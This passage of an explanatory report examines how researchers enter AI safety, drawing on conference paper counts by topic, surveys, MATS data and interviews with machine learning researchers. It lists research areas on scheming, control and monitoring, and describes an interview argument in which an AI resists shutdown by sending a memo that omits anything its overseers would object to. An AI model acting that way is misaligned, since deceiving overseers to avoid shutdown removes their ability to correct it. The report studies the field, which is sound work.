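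An example with invented numbers shows how the estimate works. If there are 90,000 academics, and *C* is 90%, *O* is 5%, *S* is 2% and *L* is 10%, the relevant fraction is 0.65%, or the equivalent of 585 academics. After the 80% discount they count as 117 dedicated researchers, more than the 37 full-time people whom Leech found posting on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The result is proportional to *L*, so if only 1% of short-term safety work helps with the long-term problem, the 117 fall to about 12. Leech had high confidence that the contribution was notable but low confidence in any particular figure, which seems right.

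Commenters mostly disputed *L* and the discount. One thought that alignment probably requires focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would seldom help with its core problems. The commenter estimated that researchers connected to effective altruism had done about 70% of the work by value. That would leave academics with 30%, which is within the same order of magnitude, as Leech had claimed. But because there are so many academics, the average one would contribute far less than Leech's discount allowed. The commenter also noted that Leech had listed nine useful academic results from about two decades, and named two from dedicated researchers in a single year that he considered more significant.

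Another commenter worried that mainstream research tends to improve AI's capabilities at least as fast as its safety. A third pointed out that safety may need several things at once, so a lot of academic work on robustness would not make up for neglecting another. Leech later concluded that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound.

Vojta, another commenter, asked how much less useful research becomes when its author doesn't know about the risk it might reduce. He said neither a 10% loss nor a 98% loss would surprise him. If the loss is large, he argued, the field could gain enormously by persuading academics to do similar work for the right reasons. This is a reason to recruit academics even if they already publish on relevant subjects, but recruitment would have to depend mainly on persuasion, since they already have publishable problems.

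Leech expected that ordinary academic incentives, such as prestige and the habit of following leading researchers, would eventually produce more alignment research than dedicated safety groups did. By 2026 the untied papers outnumbered the tied ones by more than five to one, so his forecast has held up well if judged by the number of papers rather than their value.

One compiler of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, considered papers by Dan Hendrycks borderline and would probably have left them out on reflection, because they would exist even if nobody did research out of concern about transformative AI. This is close to a counterfactual test of individual papers. Yet Hendrycks had such concerns and went on to run a safety organisation, so a paper can fail the test even though its author is committed to the field. A paper that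 looks like pure safety research may also come from someone who never writes another safety paper.

### Convenient topics

Critics of the recruiting claim have long suspected that researchers who need to publish will choose whatever is easiest to publish. The distribution of topics at the conferences somewhat supports this suspicion.

| Topic | Papers, 2019 to 2026 | What a paper might do |
|---|---|---|
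| Interpretability | 657 | Find out which parts of a model store a fact |
| Alignment training | 457 | Improve how a model learns from people's preferences |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Make a model resist altered inputs |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Find prompts that make a model misbehave |
| Safeguards | 199 | Block those prompts |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Help people judge work they can't fully check |
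| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Test whether a model could help with an attack |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watch a running model for signs of trouble |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Test whether a model hides its aims |
| Control | 9 | Limit the harm from a model nobody can trust |
| Model organisms | 5 | Train a model to misbehave, in order to study it |
| Six other topics | 111 | Study groups of agents, policy or the welfare of AI |

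The four largest topics make up 73% of the papers. Scheming and deception, the topic closest to the danger that worried Karnofsky, makes up 1.5%. Scalable oversight, dangerous capabilities, monitoring, scheming, control and model organisms together account for 320 papers, or 14%.

Several commenters on the Amsterdam student's post predicted this. One said that serious AI venues mostly want papers that show something works or explain a known phenomenon with theory. This commenter expected new money to go to problems such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make bombs, and couldn't imagine how a student would publish enough on aligning a fully autonomous agent to fill a dissertation. Another predicted that academics would prefer robustness and interpretability. A third thought that most academic safety research would do nothing to prevent extinction but that, because academia is so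 large, perhaps 0.05% of it would turn out to be critical.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) takes a harsher view. Its author, a former trader, started from about 350 known safety papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models pick out and summarise those that were clearly about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. The author concluded that most were not substantive and that most of the people who wrote them were pursuing academic reputation. This is a newcomer's impression, and a list of papers can't show why people wrote them, but it is a fair reason not to assume that the 4,000 papers came from people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

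The small numbers for scheming and control partly reflect where people publish. Much safety research appears only as preprints, company reports or blog posts, which the conference classification leaves out. The classification also gives each paper only one topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception could easily have been counted under interpretability. Research on scheming also had to wait for models capable of it. The figures are therefore better evidence of what outsiders bring to conferences than of what the whole field studies.

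Academic incentives do not fully explain the popularity of interpretability either. Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms in detail, "misguided". According to Transformer, he attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, the safety community promoted the topic itself and academics followed. In 2024, Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more practical explanation, citing students' need for advisers, free pizza, and funders' need for people to fund.

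An interpretability paper may also have little to do with safety. One commenter on Leech's post thought that at least 90% of research on explaining AI models did almost nothing to show how they work, and that much of it was pretty pictures meant to increase trust. The same commenter thought that careful work on mechanisms was still badly neglected, which is possible even in a crowded field if most researchers are doing easier work.

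The analysts who classified the conference papers considered scoring them for relevance to existential risk but found that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed. They concluded that the field should now worry less about increasing the number of papers and more about their quality and relevance, which is sensible given that the count has grown a hundredfold. The recruiting claim may therefore hold for its middle steps but still be in doubt at the last one, from safety research in general to research on severe risks.

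### Researchers who avoid the conferences

Some of the people who worry most about AI rarely submit to these conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he called a very long time at the frontier. Adam Gleave said people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. Jacob Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, said someone who expects AI to overtake people within two years may feel they have no time to write.

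David Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, argued that researchers outside academia were making a mistake by not publishing at machine learning venues. He described several conversations in which he had urged them to do so. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. He replied that they didn't know who else might contribute, and that many machine learning researchers were beginning to take the risks seriously. They then said they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that nobody had the time or wanted to. Krueger suggested that funders should make their money conditional on work that outsiders could read and assess. He also observed that not publishing protects people from competitors, because anyone who wants to enter their area has to come and talk to them.

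His argument, like Karnofsky's, depends on a NeurIPS paper reaching capable researchers who have never visited a forum about AI risk, and perhaps giving them something to work on. Krueger had another reason to want academics involved. In an interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, he said he didn't expect technical work to make AI safe enough, so people would need to agree not to build or release some systems. That would take broad support in academia and beyond, which "die hard people" who were already convinced could not achieve alone. On this view, researchers who become concerned about AI risk are useful even if they never switch to working on safety.

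The replies to Krueger were mostly about the drawbacks of publishing. One researcher thought that preparing work for a conference could halve how much real research some people did, or worse, if it affected which problems they chose. He had moved into neuroscience-related alignment work two years earlier and published no peer-reviewed papers on it. He believed that many more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on journal articles. Sometimes he read a neuroscience paper closely and contacted its author, who told him that he might be the first person to read it that closely apart from collaborators and referees. Others doubted that forum posts protected anybody from competition, since the posts are free and often easier to read than papers.

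David Manheim agreed with Krueger, arguing that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. He also thought reviewers would quickly find that some forum research repeated existing work. Academics who study language have similarly complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and then rediscover old methods.

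Nobody in the exchange had evidence of how many outsiders a typical conference paper brings in. Manheim later saw significant movement towards academic publishing, which fits the rise in papers with a tie to a safety organisation. But the number of papers without such a tie grew even faster. Either the insiders' papers attracted a lot of outsiders, or most of the outsiders would have come without them.

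Some people who find the conferences unsuitable are starting a journal, described in *An Alignment Journal* (2026). They think conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities and rely on rushed reviewers, while traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment. Forums are fast, but only the most popular posts get close attention from experts. The journal plans to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 a paper. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work, with bonuses for speed and for writing a short public guide to the paper's strengths and weaknesses. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and chosen as the basis for the guide, would earn $1,500.

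The new journal grew out of the *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), which was also meant to connect the Alignment Forum with academia and had nine workshop papers in its first issue. The journal has a year's funding from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It first invited submissions from selected authors and planned to open them to everyone in October 2026.

*The Alignment Journal*'s criteria for a publishable problem are almost the opposite of the conferences'. According to the announcement of its editors and scope, a paper's main claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors will decline without review benchmark papers, attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and interpretability findings that make no formal claim. Hendrycks and his colleagues, by contrast, had offered prizes for benchmarks. Interpretability, adversarial robustness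 and red-teaming make up 53% of the safety papers at the conferences, and many of those would presumably not meet the journal's criteria.

The journal therefore seems more likely to attract mathematicians and theorists than typical machine learning students. Some have already moved into AI safety. Daniel Murfet, one of the journal's senior editors, left the equivalent of a tenured post in mathematics at the University of Melbourne and now leads research at Timaeus, where he studies how neural networks learn. Jacob Tsimerman, an adviser to the journal, won a Fields Medal in 2026 for work in arithmetic geometry and is now also on OpenAI's safety team. The announcement does not give their reasons, but Tsimerman's recent work includes a classification of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, which suggests that concern about AI's risks played some part in his case.

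For a machine learning student, conference papers still count for more. The journal will consider a conference paper only if its authors have substantially extended it, so a student would have to do extra work for a publication that employers may not yet recognise. Mainstream conferences are also making more room for the subject. Language Log's *Alignment* noted that AAAI, a long-established AI conference, had announced a special track on alignment for 2026 whose topics include reward modelling, so a student who wants to publish on that no longer needs a separate venue.

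## How safety researchers say they entered the field

A conference paper shows that someone worked on safety but not why they started. Researchers who have described how they entered the field mostly credit books, career advice, organisations and friends, and seldom a research problem. This counts against the claim that publishable problems recruited them, but less than it first appears to, because nearly all of them came to the surveys and interviews through effective altruism or the safety community, and hardly any of the organisers asked them directly why they had entered the field.

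### Counting the field

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. He put non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, at another 100 FTEs in 2022 and 500 in 2025. For the 2025 technical figure, he listed 70 organisations, 68 of them still active, and roughly guessed how many people did safety research at each one, using staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. His estimates included 50 FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

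McAleese's newer list also includes organisations he had missed the first time, so the field may not have doubled in those three years. Organisations founded before 2023 account for about 400 of the FTEs on the newer list. If they were already at their present size in 2022, as his model assumes, the field has grown by only a little over half. Most were probably smaller then, so the field probably grew faster than that. The same assumption makes his figures for earlier years too high, since it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. Somebody who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

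McAleese's estimates also leave out most academics. The newer list includes about fifteen university groups, with roughly 130 FTEs in total. But he looked for organisations known for safety work, so, as he acknowledged, he would miss a professor who spends most of the year testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and the rest developing alignment methods. He may also have undercounted the groups he included. For example, he gave CHAI 10 FTEs, while one of its researchers estimated 18. Most safety papers at the main conferences have no visible tie to a dedicated organisation, so the people McAleese counted, who are also the people surveys usually reach, are probably a minority of those who publish on safety.

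McAleese does not seem to have published a figure for 2026, but it would presumably be higher. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, said in a January 2026 interview (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution) that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year and that FAR AI was doubling.

### What people in the field credit

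The most detailed survey is one that Open Philanthropy ran in autumn 2020, which Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways*. It covered people who were doing, or interested in, work to improve the very long-run future. Some worked on AI risk and others on biosecurity or on building up effective altruism, and Rose does not give separate results for AI. Open Philanthropy offered 242 people $200 each to answer about three hours of questions, and 217 replied. Among respondents, 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 68% had studied a scientific or technical subject.

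Rose thought that most of the influences people described occurred between 2015 and 2018, when "Concrete Problems" was new. So if the paper had brought many of these people into safety, it should have been prominent in their answers.

Open Philanthropy asked respondents to choose the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. About 38% of the 867 answers named a particular organisation, person, piece of writing or discussion group. Among these answers, organisations got roughly 40% of the credit, conversations and other direct contact with people 30%, writing 15%, and groups 10%. Books, essays and papers therefore made up only about 6% of all answers. The roughly 62% of answers outside these categories varied widely and included medical school and a generally altruistic mindset.

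80,000 Hours, local and university effective altruism groups, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (mainly through its conferences) were among the influences that ranked highest across several ways of scoring the answers. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also ranked well, as did the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer. None of these is a research agenda for machine learning. OpenAI scored highly on some measures, largely because its employees credited it. Open Philanthropy published only the top ten on each measure, so "Concrete Problems" may have received some credit below the top ten.

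The wording of the question may have caused the survey to miss some problem-first entrants, though. Someone who took up safety because they liked a mathematical puzzle might not think the puzzle increased the good they would do. Even the people who credited Bostrom might have been interested in a technical problem before they read him. The published results aren't detailed enough to classify any of the 217 as problem-first or concern-first. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a later edition of the survey.

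Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, who work at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024). This sample is closer to the right population. Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been involved in the field for less than two years, so most had arrived in 2022 or later. But the write-up reports no question about how or why they entered the field, so they can't be sorted on that basis either.

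More than 60% of the safety researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. This shows they were worried in 2024, but they may have come for a research problem and become worried afterwards. They were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. Berg and colleagues suspected this was because both offered "tangible, measurable, and prestigious progress" in the short term, which hints that publishable problems appealed to the researchers. If they were right, ordinary research incentives affect which safety problems people choose, whatever brought them into the field.

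### Eleven routes into safety

Interviews are better for finding out whether worry about AI or interest in a problem came first. Nonlinear, an organisation that supports work on AI risk, interviewed eleven safety researchers about their careers and published a short summary of each route. The last column below applies this report's definitions, and "unclear" means that the summary does not say which came first.

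| Researcher | Earlier studies or work | What the summary credits | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | PhD in AI | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Concern-first |
| Justin Shovelain | None before he began reading about the risk | Online discussions of existential risk from about 2003 | Concern-first |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Machine learning at IBM | A blog article, then worry about the pace of AI | Concern-first |
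| Ramana Kumar | PhD on formal verification | Yudkowsky's essays and a MIRI workshop | Concern-first |
| Scott Emmons | Mathematics and computer science | *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours | Concern-first |
| Stephen Casper | Biology and bioinformatics | *Superintelligence* | Concern-first |
| John Wentworth | Data science | Interest in the nature of agency | Problem-first |
| Vael Gates | PhD in neuroscience | Interest in computational models of thinking | Problem-first |
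| Dan Hendrycks | Computer science | A book on ethics and personal advice | Unclear |
| Ethan Perez | PhD in machine learning | 80,000 Hours, then a paper on debate | Unclear |
| William Saunders | Machine learning at Google | Early writing on rationality and effective altruism | Unclear |

Six of the eleven entered the field through concern about AI, two entered through a research problem, and three can't be classified. All eleven were at least familiar with effective altruism or with the rationalist community, a related group interested in better reasoning. *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours each influenced three people's decisions. Bajgar's route is almost the reverse of what Karnofsky hoped for. He attended the large AI conferences for his job at IBM and gradually became worried because the field was moving fast and few people there were thinking about the long-term effects. The conferences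 helped to recruit him because their lack of safety research bothered him.

Wentworth is the clearest case of someone who came to safety through a problem. He had come across AI safety at college but hadn't made it a priority. During five years as a data scientist, he became fascinated by agency, or what it means for something to pursue goals, at first without thinking about AI. In 2018 he left his job at a start-up, and MIRI happened to publish *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays on similar questions. He attended MIRI's summer programme and then got a grant to work on safety. An interesting problem evidently drew him in, but it was the kind of abstract question that "Concrete Problems" was meant to move beyond, and MIRI had presented it in online essays. His case supports the idea that problems recruit people, but not that the problems have to be publishable at a machine learning conference.

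Gates's path is closer to what CHAI wanted to achieve. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Gates came to CHAI through an interest in modelling how people think. There they first met effective altruists and people worried about AI, and later became concerned themselves. But Gates did only one technical safety project during the PhD, did not make safety a focus of the thesis, and told Nonlinear that they should not count as an AI safety researcher. Gates later combined social science with efforts to build the safety community, so CHAI may have gained the field an organiser rather than a machine learning researcher.

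Only Perez's summary credits a technical paper. He went into machine learning because 80,000 Hours suggested it could do a lot of good, and he enjoyed his first research project. He moved towards safety during his PhD, particularly after reading "AI Safety via Debate", which proposes debate as a method of oversight. This is good evidence that a concrete proposal can change what a machine learning researcher works on. However, Perez was already looking for useful work, and it is unclear whether he was worried about AI before he read the paper.

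Short summaries may also leave out papers that mattered. Turner's route closely matches that of the doctoral student who picked a problem from "Concrete Problems", won an internship at CHAI and changed advisers, and the two may well be the same person. If they are, the summary is right that *Superintelligence* convinced him but omits the paper that gave him something to work on. For Rohin Shah, too, concern came before the research problems.

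Thomas Larsen says, in an account reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that without MATS he would have been "independently learning infra-bayesianism because I liked math". Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly, and some alignment researchers study it. Larsen did not yet have his own view about which parts of alignment were important. MATS therefore doesn't seem to have recruited him to the subject, but it helped him choose problems because they mattered rather than because he enjoyed the mathematics. He worked at MIRI and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. Larsen does not say why he first became interested in alignment, so his account is only partly a problem-first one.

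None of these people quite matches the researcher in Karnofsky's argument, who works happily in mainstream machine learning until a good safety problem comes along. Alex Irpan comes closest, since he moved from robotics to DeepMind's safety team once there was plenty of practical work to do.

### The people who train at MATS

MATS places people with experienced safety researchers for a few months of research. It has more than 440 alumni, who work at a large share of the field's organisations, so their backgrounds are useful evidence of where recent safety researchers came from. Most were not established machine learning researchers. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median participant is 27, that about 15% have a PhD and that 20% have no bachelor's degree. MATS reports that 48% of participants in its winter 2023–24 programme were still studying for a degree.

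Like MATS, Anthropic had few machine learning PhDs, according to an employee's reply to Nonlinear. The company had none on its technical staff when the employee surveyed their backgrounds, though it had since hired two. So at least early on, one of the main employers of safety researchers was finding its staff outside the group Karnofsky had in mind.

MATS also selects for concern about AI. It looked for technical research experience and a strong motivation to work on alignment, "particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk". It advertised its summer 2023 programme to AI safety student groups, on Twitter, and on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. A computer vision researcher who had never worried about AI would probably not have heard about the programme, and might not have been admitted.

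Many MATS participants would have worked on alignment anyway, at least for a while. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 group what they might otherwise have done that season, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% mentioned it with one, and 21% mentioned working at a technology company on something else. People could give several answers, so the two alignment groups may overlap, and at most 37% mentioned alignment research. The 21% are more likely to include recruits to the field, although someone who spent the winter at a technology company might still have moved into safety in the spring.

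MATS separately surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment and another 29% were researching it independently. Together they make up 78% of respondents, but the share of all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if nobody else stayed in the field, to about 90%, if everyone else did. The true figure is probably well above the minimum, since some alumni who didn't reply may also work on alignment.

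The MATS stipend does not seem to have been the main attraction. It was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, yet 30% of the alumni said they would have taken part without pay. By contrast, most graduates of the Center for AI Safety's summer programme said they would not have. MATS may have attracted people who were more committed or had more savings.

MATS may have recruited at least one of its alumni to technical work. This person wrote that without MATS "I likely wouldn't have gone into technical research" and wasn't sure whether the change was for the better. When MATS asked about publications, 78% of respondents said theirs possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. But someone whose paper depended on MATS could still have chosen safety before applying. Alumni most valued their mentors and the other participants, which fits the importance of personal contact in Open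 Philanthropy's survey.

Publication mattered to many of these people after they had chosen safety, although a good research problem had not brought them to MATS. Of the alumni who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong. MATS reports that 75% of one group of participants still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment when they finished.

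The alumni survey does not report whether interest or concern came first. Its respondents and those of Open Philanthropy, AE Studio and Nonlinear total about 425 people, some of whom may be counted more than once. Only eight of them, all Nonlinear respondents, are described clearly enough to tell which came first.

### How the samples affect the answer

How organisers found people probably matters most. Open Philanthropy asked its advisers to recommend people with promising careers, and wanted people familiar enough with effective altruism not to find the questions strange. Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through LessWrong. Both methods favour people who entered the field because they were worried about AI, and inflate the credit given to books, groups and career advice from the effective altruism and LessWrong communities. They miss researchers who began publishing on safety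 at a machine learning conference.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 600 people work in safety organisations, and 80% of them entered the field through concern. Another 1,800 publish on safety elsewhere, and 20% of them entered that way. A perfect survey of the first group would find 80%, but the figure for all 2,400 people would be 35%. No survey has measured the percentage for the second group, and it could be higher or lower than 20%.

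People who left the field are missing too. Rose points out that Open Philanthropy mostly heard success stories from people who had stayed on the path, and Nonlinear warned of the same bias. People who fear a catastrophe have a reason to stay when the work gets dull, so they may leave less often than people who came for an interesting problem and can find a more interesting one elsewhere. If so, surveys of people still in the field make problem-first entry look rarer than it was. These surveys also make entry look more successful than it was, because they leave out people who tried a safety project and gave up.

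Researchers' recollections can overstate either their early concern about AI or their interest in the technical problems. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, as formative in their decision to join the field. They may be right, but a book is easier to remember than a slow change of research interests over several years, and it makes a better story. People who became worried after they began working on safety may also come to remember the worry as their reason for starting, which would make concern look like a more common reason for entry within the safety community. An academic talking to sceptical colleagues might instead emphasise the technical problem because it sounds more respectable.

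Open Philanthropy's survey shows how unstable such answers can be. Open Philanthropy first let respondents name anything that had helped them, then asked about 34 listed organisations, works and discussion groups. It ranked 13th or 15th itself when people answered freely, but first or second when they saw its name on the list. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth gave inconsistent answers to the two sets of questions about what had helped them most. Respondents also knew who was asking, and their replies were not anonymous. Including "Concrete Problems" on such a list would probably raise its apparent influence, while leaving it off could hide an influence that people had half forgotten.

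Open Philanthropy's survey and probably all of Nonlinear's interviews predate ChatGPT, so they can't explain most of the recent growth in safety papers. They may understate the influence of practical problems, such as a model that keeps failing in use, and of the public alarm that followed ChatGPT.

Most of these biases make problem-first entry look rarer than it was, so the surveys are weak evidence that it was rare among mainstream researchers. They are better evidence about the dedicated organisations, because Open Philanthropy surveyed a large part of the group it was interested in, at about the right time, and its respondents could have credited a research paper as easily as a book. That part of the field seems to have grown mainly through personal contact and ideas about doing good.

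### Applications to MATS

The roughly twentyfold rise in MATS applications over three years, which might suggest that newcomers are now arriving from everywhere, implies that applications multiplied by about 2.7 every year. Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, put the growth at 70% a year, or about fivefold over three years. The two figures may refer to different periods or to different stages of the application. The numbers of completed applications in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* have grown more slowly still.

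| Programme | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Sixth (summer 2024) | 1,184 |
| Seventh | 878 |
| Eighth | 1,454 |
| Ninth | 1,296 |
| Tenth (summer 2026) | 2,210 |

Applications nearly doubled between the sixth programme and the tenth. If the twentyfold rise ended with the 1,454 applications to the eighth programme, it must have begun with only about 70. That is possible because MATS started small. Kidd joined its pilot with about four others, whom the organisers had picked from an introductory course on AI safety without taking open applications. Much of the rise may therefore reflect MATS becoming better known rather than more people wanting to work on safety.

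In 2026, 569 applicants, or about 26%, had applied before, and about 1,640 were applying for the first time, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Most of the returning applicants had presumably been turned down and still wanted to do safety research.

These numbers don't show what the applicants worked on before. MATS has published their levels of education, but its table and its written summary disagree about whether the share with doctorates has been rising or falling, so the figures can't show whether more established researchers are applying. Some applicants were not machine learning researchers, because MATS also offers places in policy and governance. Each application counts the same, whether it came from a student who had read about extinction, an engineer looking for a better job or a machine learning researcher with an idea for an experiment.

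Other evidence suggests that at least some of the new interest starts with concern. Kidd relayed a report that applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, were growing 4.7-fold a year, even faster than applications to MATS. Someone who studies the risks before looking for a research project is following the concern-first route. But Kidd recommends such a course to people applying to MATS, so some of those taking it may only be preparing an application.

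MATS made about 120 offers in 2026, roughly one for every 18 applications. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and concluded that safety organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise newcomers, which kept promising candidates out of the field. An established professor who took up safety could supervise some of these candidates, but MATS is designed mainly for people earlier in their careers.

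A publication record helps applicants get one of those places. In its review of five selection rounds, MATS (2026) recommended that reviewers keep considering publication records, which had been the most consistent predictor of participants' performance. Its standard coding test predicted who would get in but not how mentors would later rate their work. A student who wants to join the programme therefore has a good reason to find a publishable safety problem first, even if they are applying because they worry about AI.

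## What researchers outside safety say would draw them in

People who apply to MATS already want to work on safety, so their reasons can't show what would draw researchers who never apply. Suppose 60% of safety researchers had read "Concrete Problems" before they entered the field. That would not be good evidence that the paper recruited them if 60% of the researchers who stayed out had read it too.

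Several people have asked researchers outside the field what they think of AI risk and safety research. Most approve of the research, and a few say they might do it if they had a specific question to work on, much as Karnofsky would have expected. But approval and stated interest have predicted poorly what researchers did.

### Interviews with 97 researchers

Vael Gates, a former CHAI student, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. *Interviews* reports that Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* explains that Gates emailed strangers and paid participants. The emails described a study of how researchers see AI and its future, and did not mention safety. Few people replied, so those who did were probably friendlier than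 average.

In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented researchers with two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have a reason to avoid being shut off, whatever their goals. For example, an AI that runs a company and needs people to approve its plans might send them a one-page memo that leaves out anything they would object to.

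Fifty-five of the 97 accepted the first argument at some point, and 55 accepted the second, though they were not all the same people. These counts are generous because they include people who agreed and later had doubts. Those who disagreed often said that designers would not give a system such a goal, or that testing and human oversight would catch the problem. Seventeen people thought misuse of AI was a bigger worry.

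In Gates (2022), *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, the people who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers) and tended to work at higher-ranked universities. Gates looked at dozens of such relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of them may be due to chance.

Gates also asked many of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, 13 were interested but had reservations, and 35 said no. The other 46 gave no clear answer, mostly because Gates had not asked them. Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. The 13 are about a quarter of those who answered, but the share of all 97 researchers who were open to the work was probably closer to 13%.

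Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem or have a more specific research question or some incentive. Many of those who said no had other priorities or skills, and some wanted to see the problem in existing systems first. Gates concluded that people hoping to interest researchers should offer them concrete projects close to their current work "rather than general philosophical ideas". This is the best support from outside the field for the recruiting claim. But Gates was thinking of researchers who add an alignment project to their existing work, which may not count as recruitment.

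Accepting the first argument made little difference to whether people were interested in working on alignment. Among those who answered the question about it, nine of the 37 who had accepted the argument were interested, as were four of the 13 who had never accepted it. These numbers are small, and Gates may have asked only the friendlier sceptics. Beliefs about the future of AI seemed to matter more, since nobody who thought AI would never be able to do all human jobs expressed interest.

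### Five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the participants again, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work. Only four people didn't reply, so their answers couldn't have changed these figures much. But Gates found it hard to know what the new actions were. Someone who started a safety project would count, and so might someone who raised the subject with a colleague. The number of recruits among the 82 could therefore be anywhere from zero to 12.

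None of the 12 who took some new action had told Gates they were interested in working on alignment. They had either said no or not answered. Among those who had said no and replied to the follow-up, 7 of 28 took some new action. If the 11 interested people who replied had been equally likely to act, about three would have done so, and the chance of none acting would be 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. Gates made many comparisons, so the result could still be due to chance. Some people may also have said they were interested just to end the interview politely.

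### A test of reading materials

Gates also helped run a test of introductory texts and talks on AI safety, reported in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. About 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2021, went through eight pieces that took about three and a half hours in total. They rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

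The researchers preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, who studies language models. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from AI ranked last. Readers commonly complained that the pieces were too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears, or lacked empirical evidence. Many wanted to hear from AI researchers.

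The exact ranking is not very reliable. One commenter calculated that if readers had liked the top two pieces equally, chance would produce a gap that large 29% of the time. Readers could see who had written each piece, so a well-known name may have helped. Everyone also read the pieces in the same order, and the three least popular came one after another in the middle.

A commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* noticed that some of the pieces researchers preferred were less insistent about existential risk, and feared that gentler introductions might lead people to less relevant topics. In the LessWrong discussion of the same test, another reader argued that the researchers disliked the content and not just the presentation, and that it would have been better to ask them how much each piece had changed their minds.

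Even if the researchers had changed their minds, that would be much weaker evidence than if they had changed careers. Reading an essay and liking it takes half an hour and carries no risk, whereas a student who changes fields can lose an adviser and a year of papers. The researchers also knew that someone wanted their opinion of the material, but nobody asked them to do anything with it.

The organisers recommended more "collections of problems that ML researchers can begin to address immediately", but had not tested one. The closest of the eight pieces was Paul Christiano's overview of research directions, which came sixth. It was a talk about the whole field and did not offer readers a problem matched to their skills.

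A better test would give half of a random sample an argument about risk and the other half a research problem from their own subfield, then check a year or two later who had worked on safety. Suppose 15% of the first group did so and 30% of the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118 people.

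That is only a little over twice as many people as Gates interviewed, though a smaller effect would need far more.

### Support for more safety research

Katja Grace's AI Impacts has asked much larger groups, in three surveys, whether society should give AI safety research more priority. The results appear in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

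| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Responses | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 48% |
| 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 69% |
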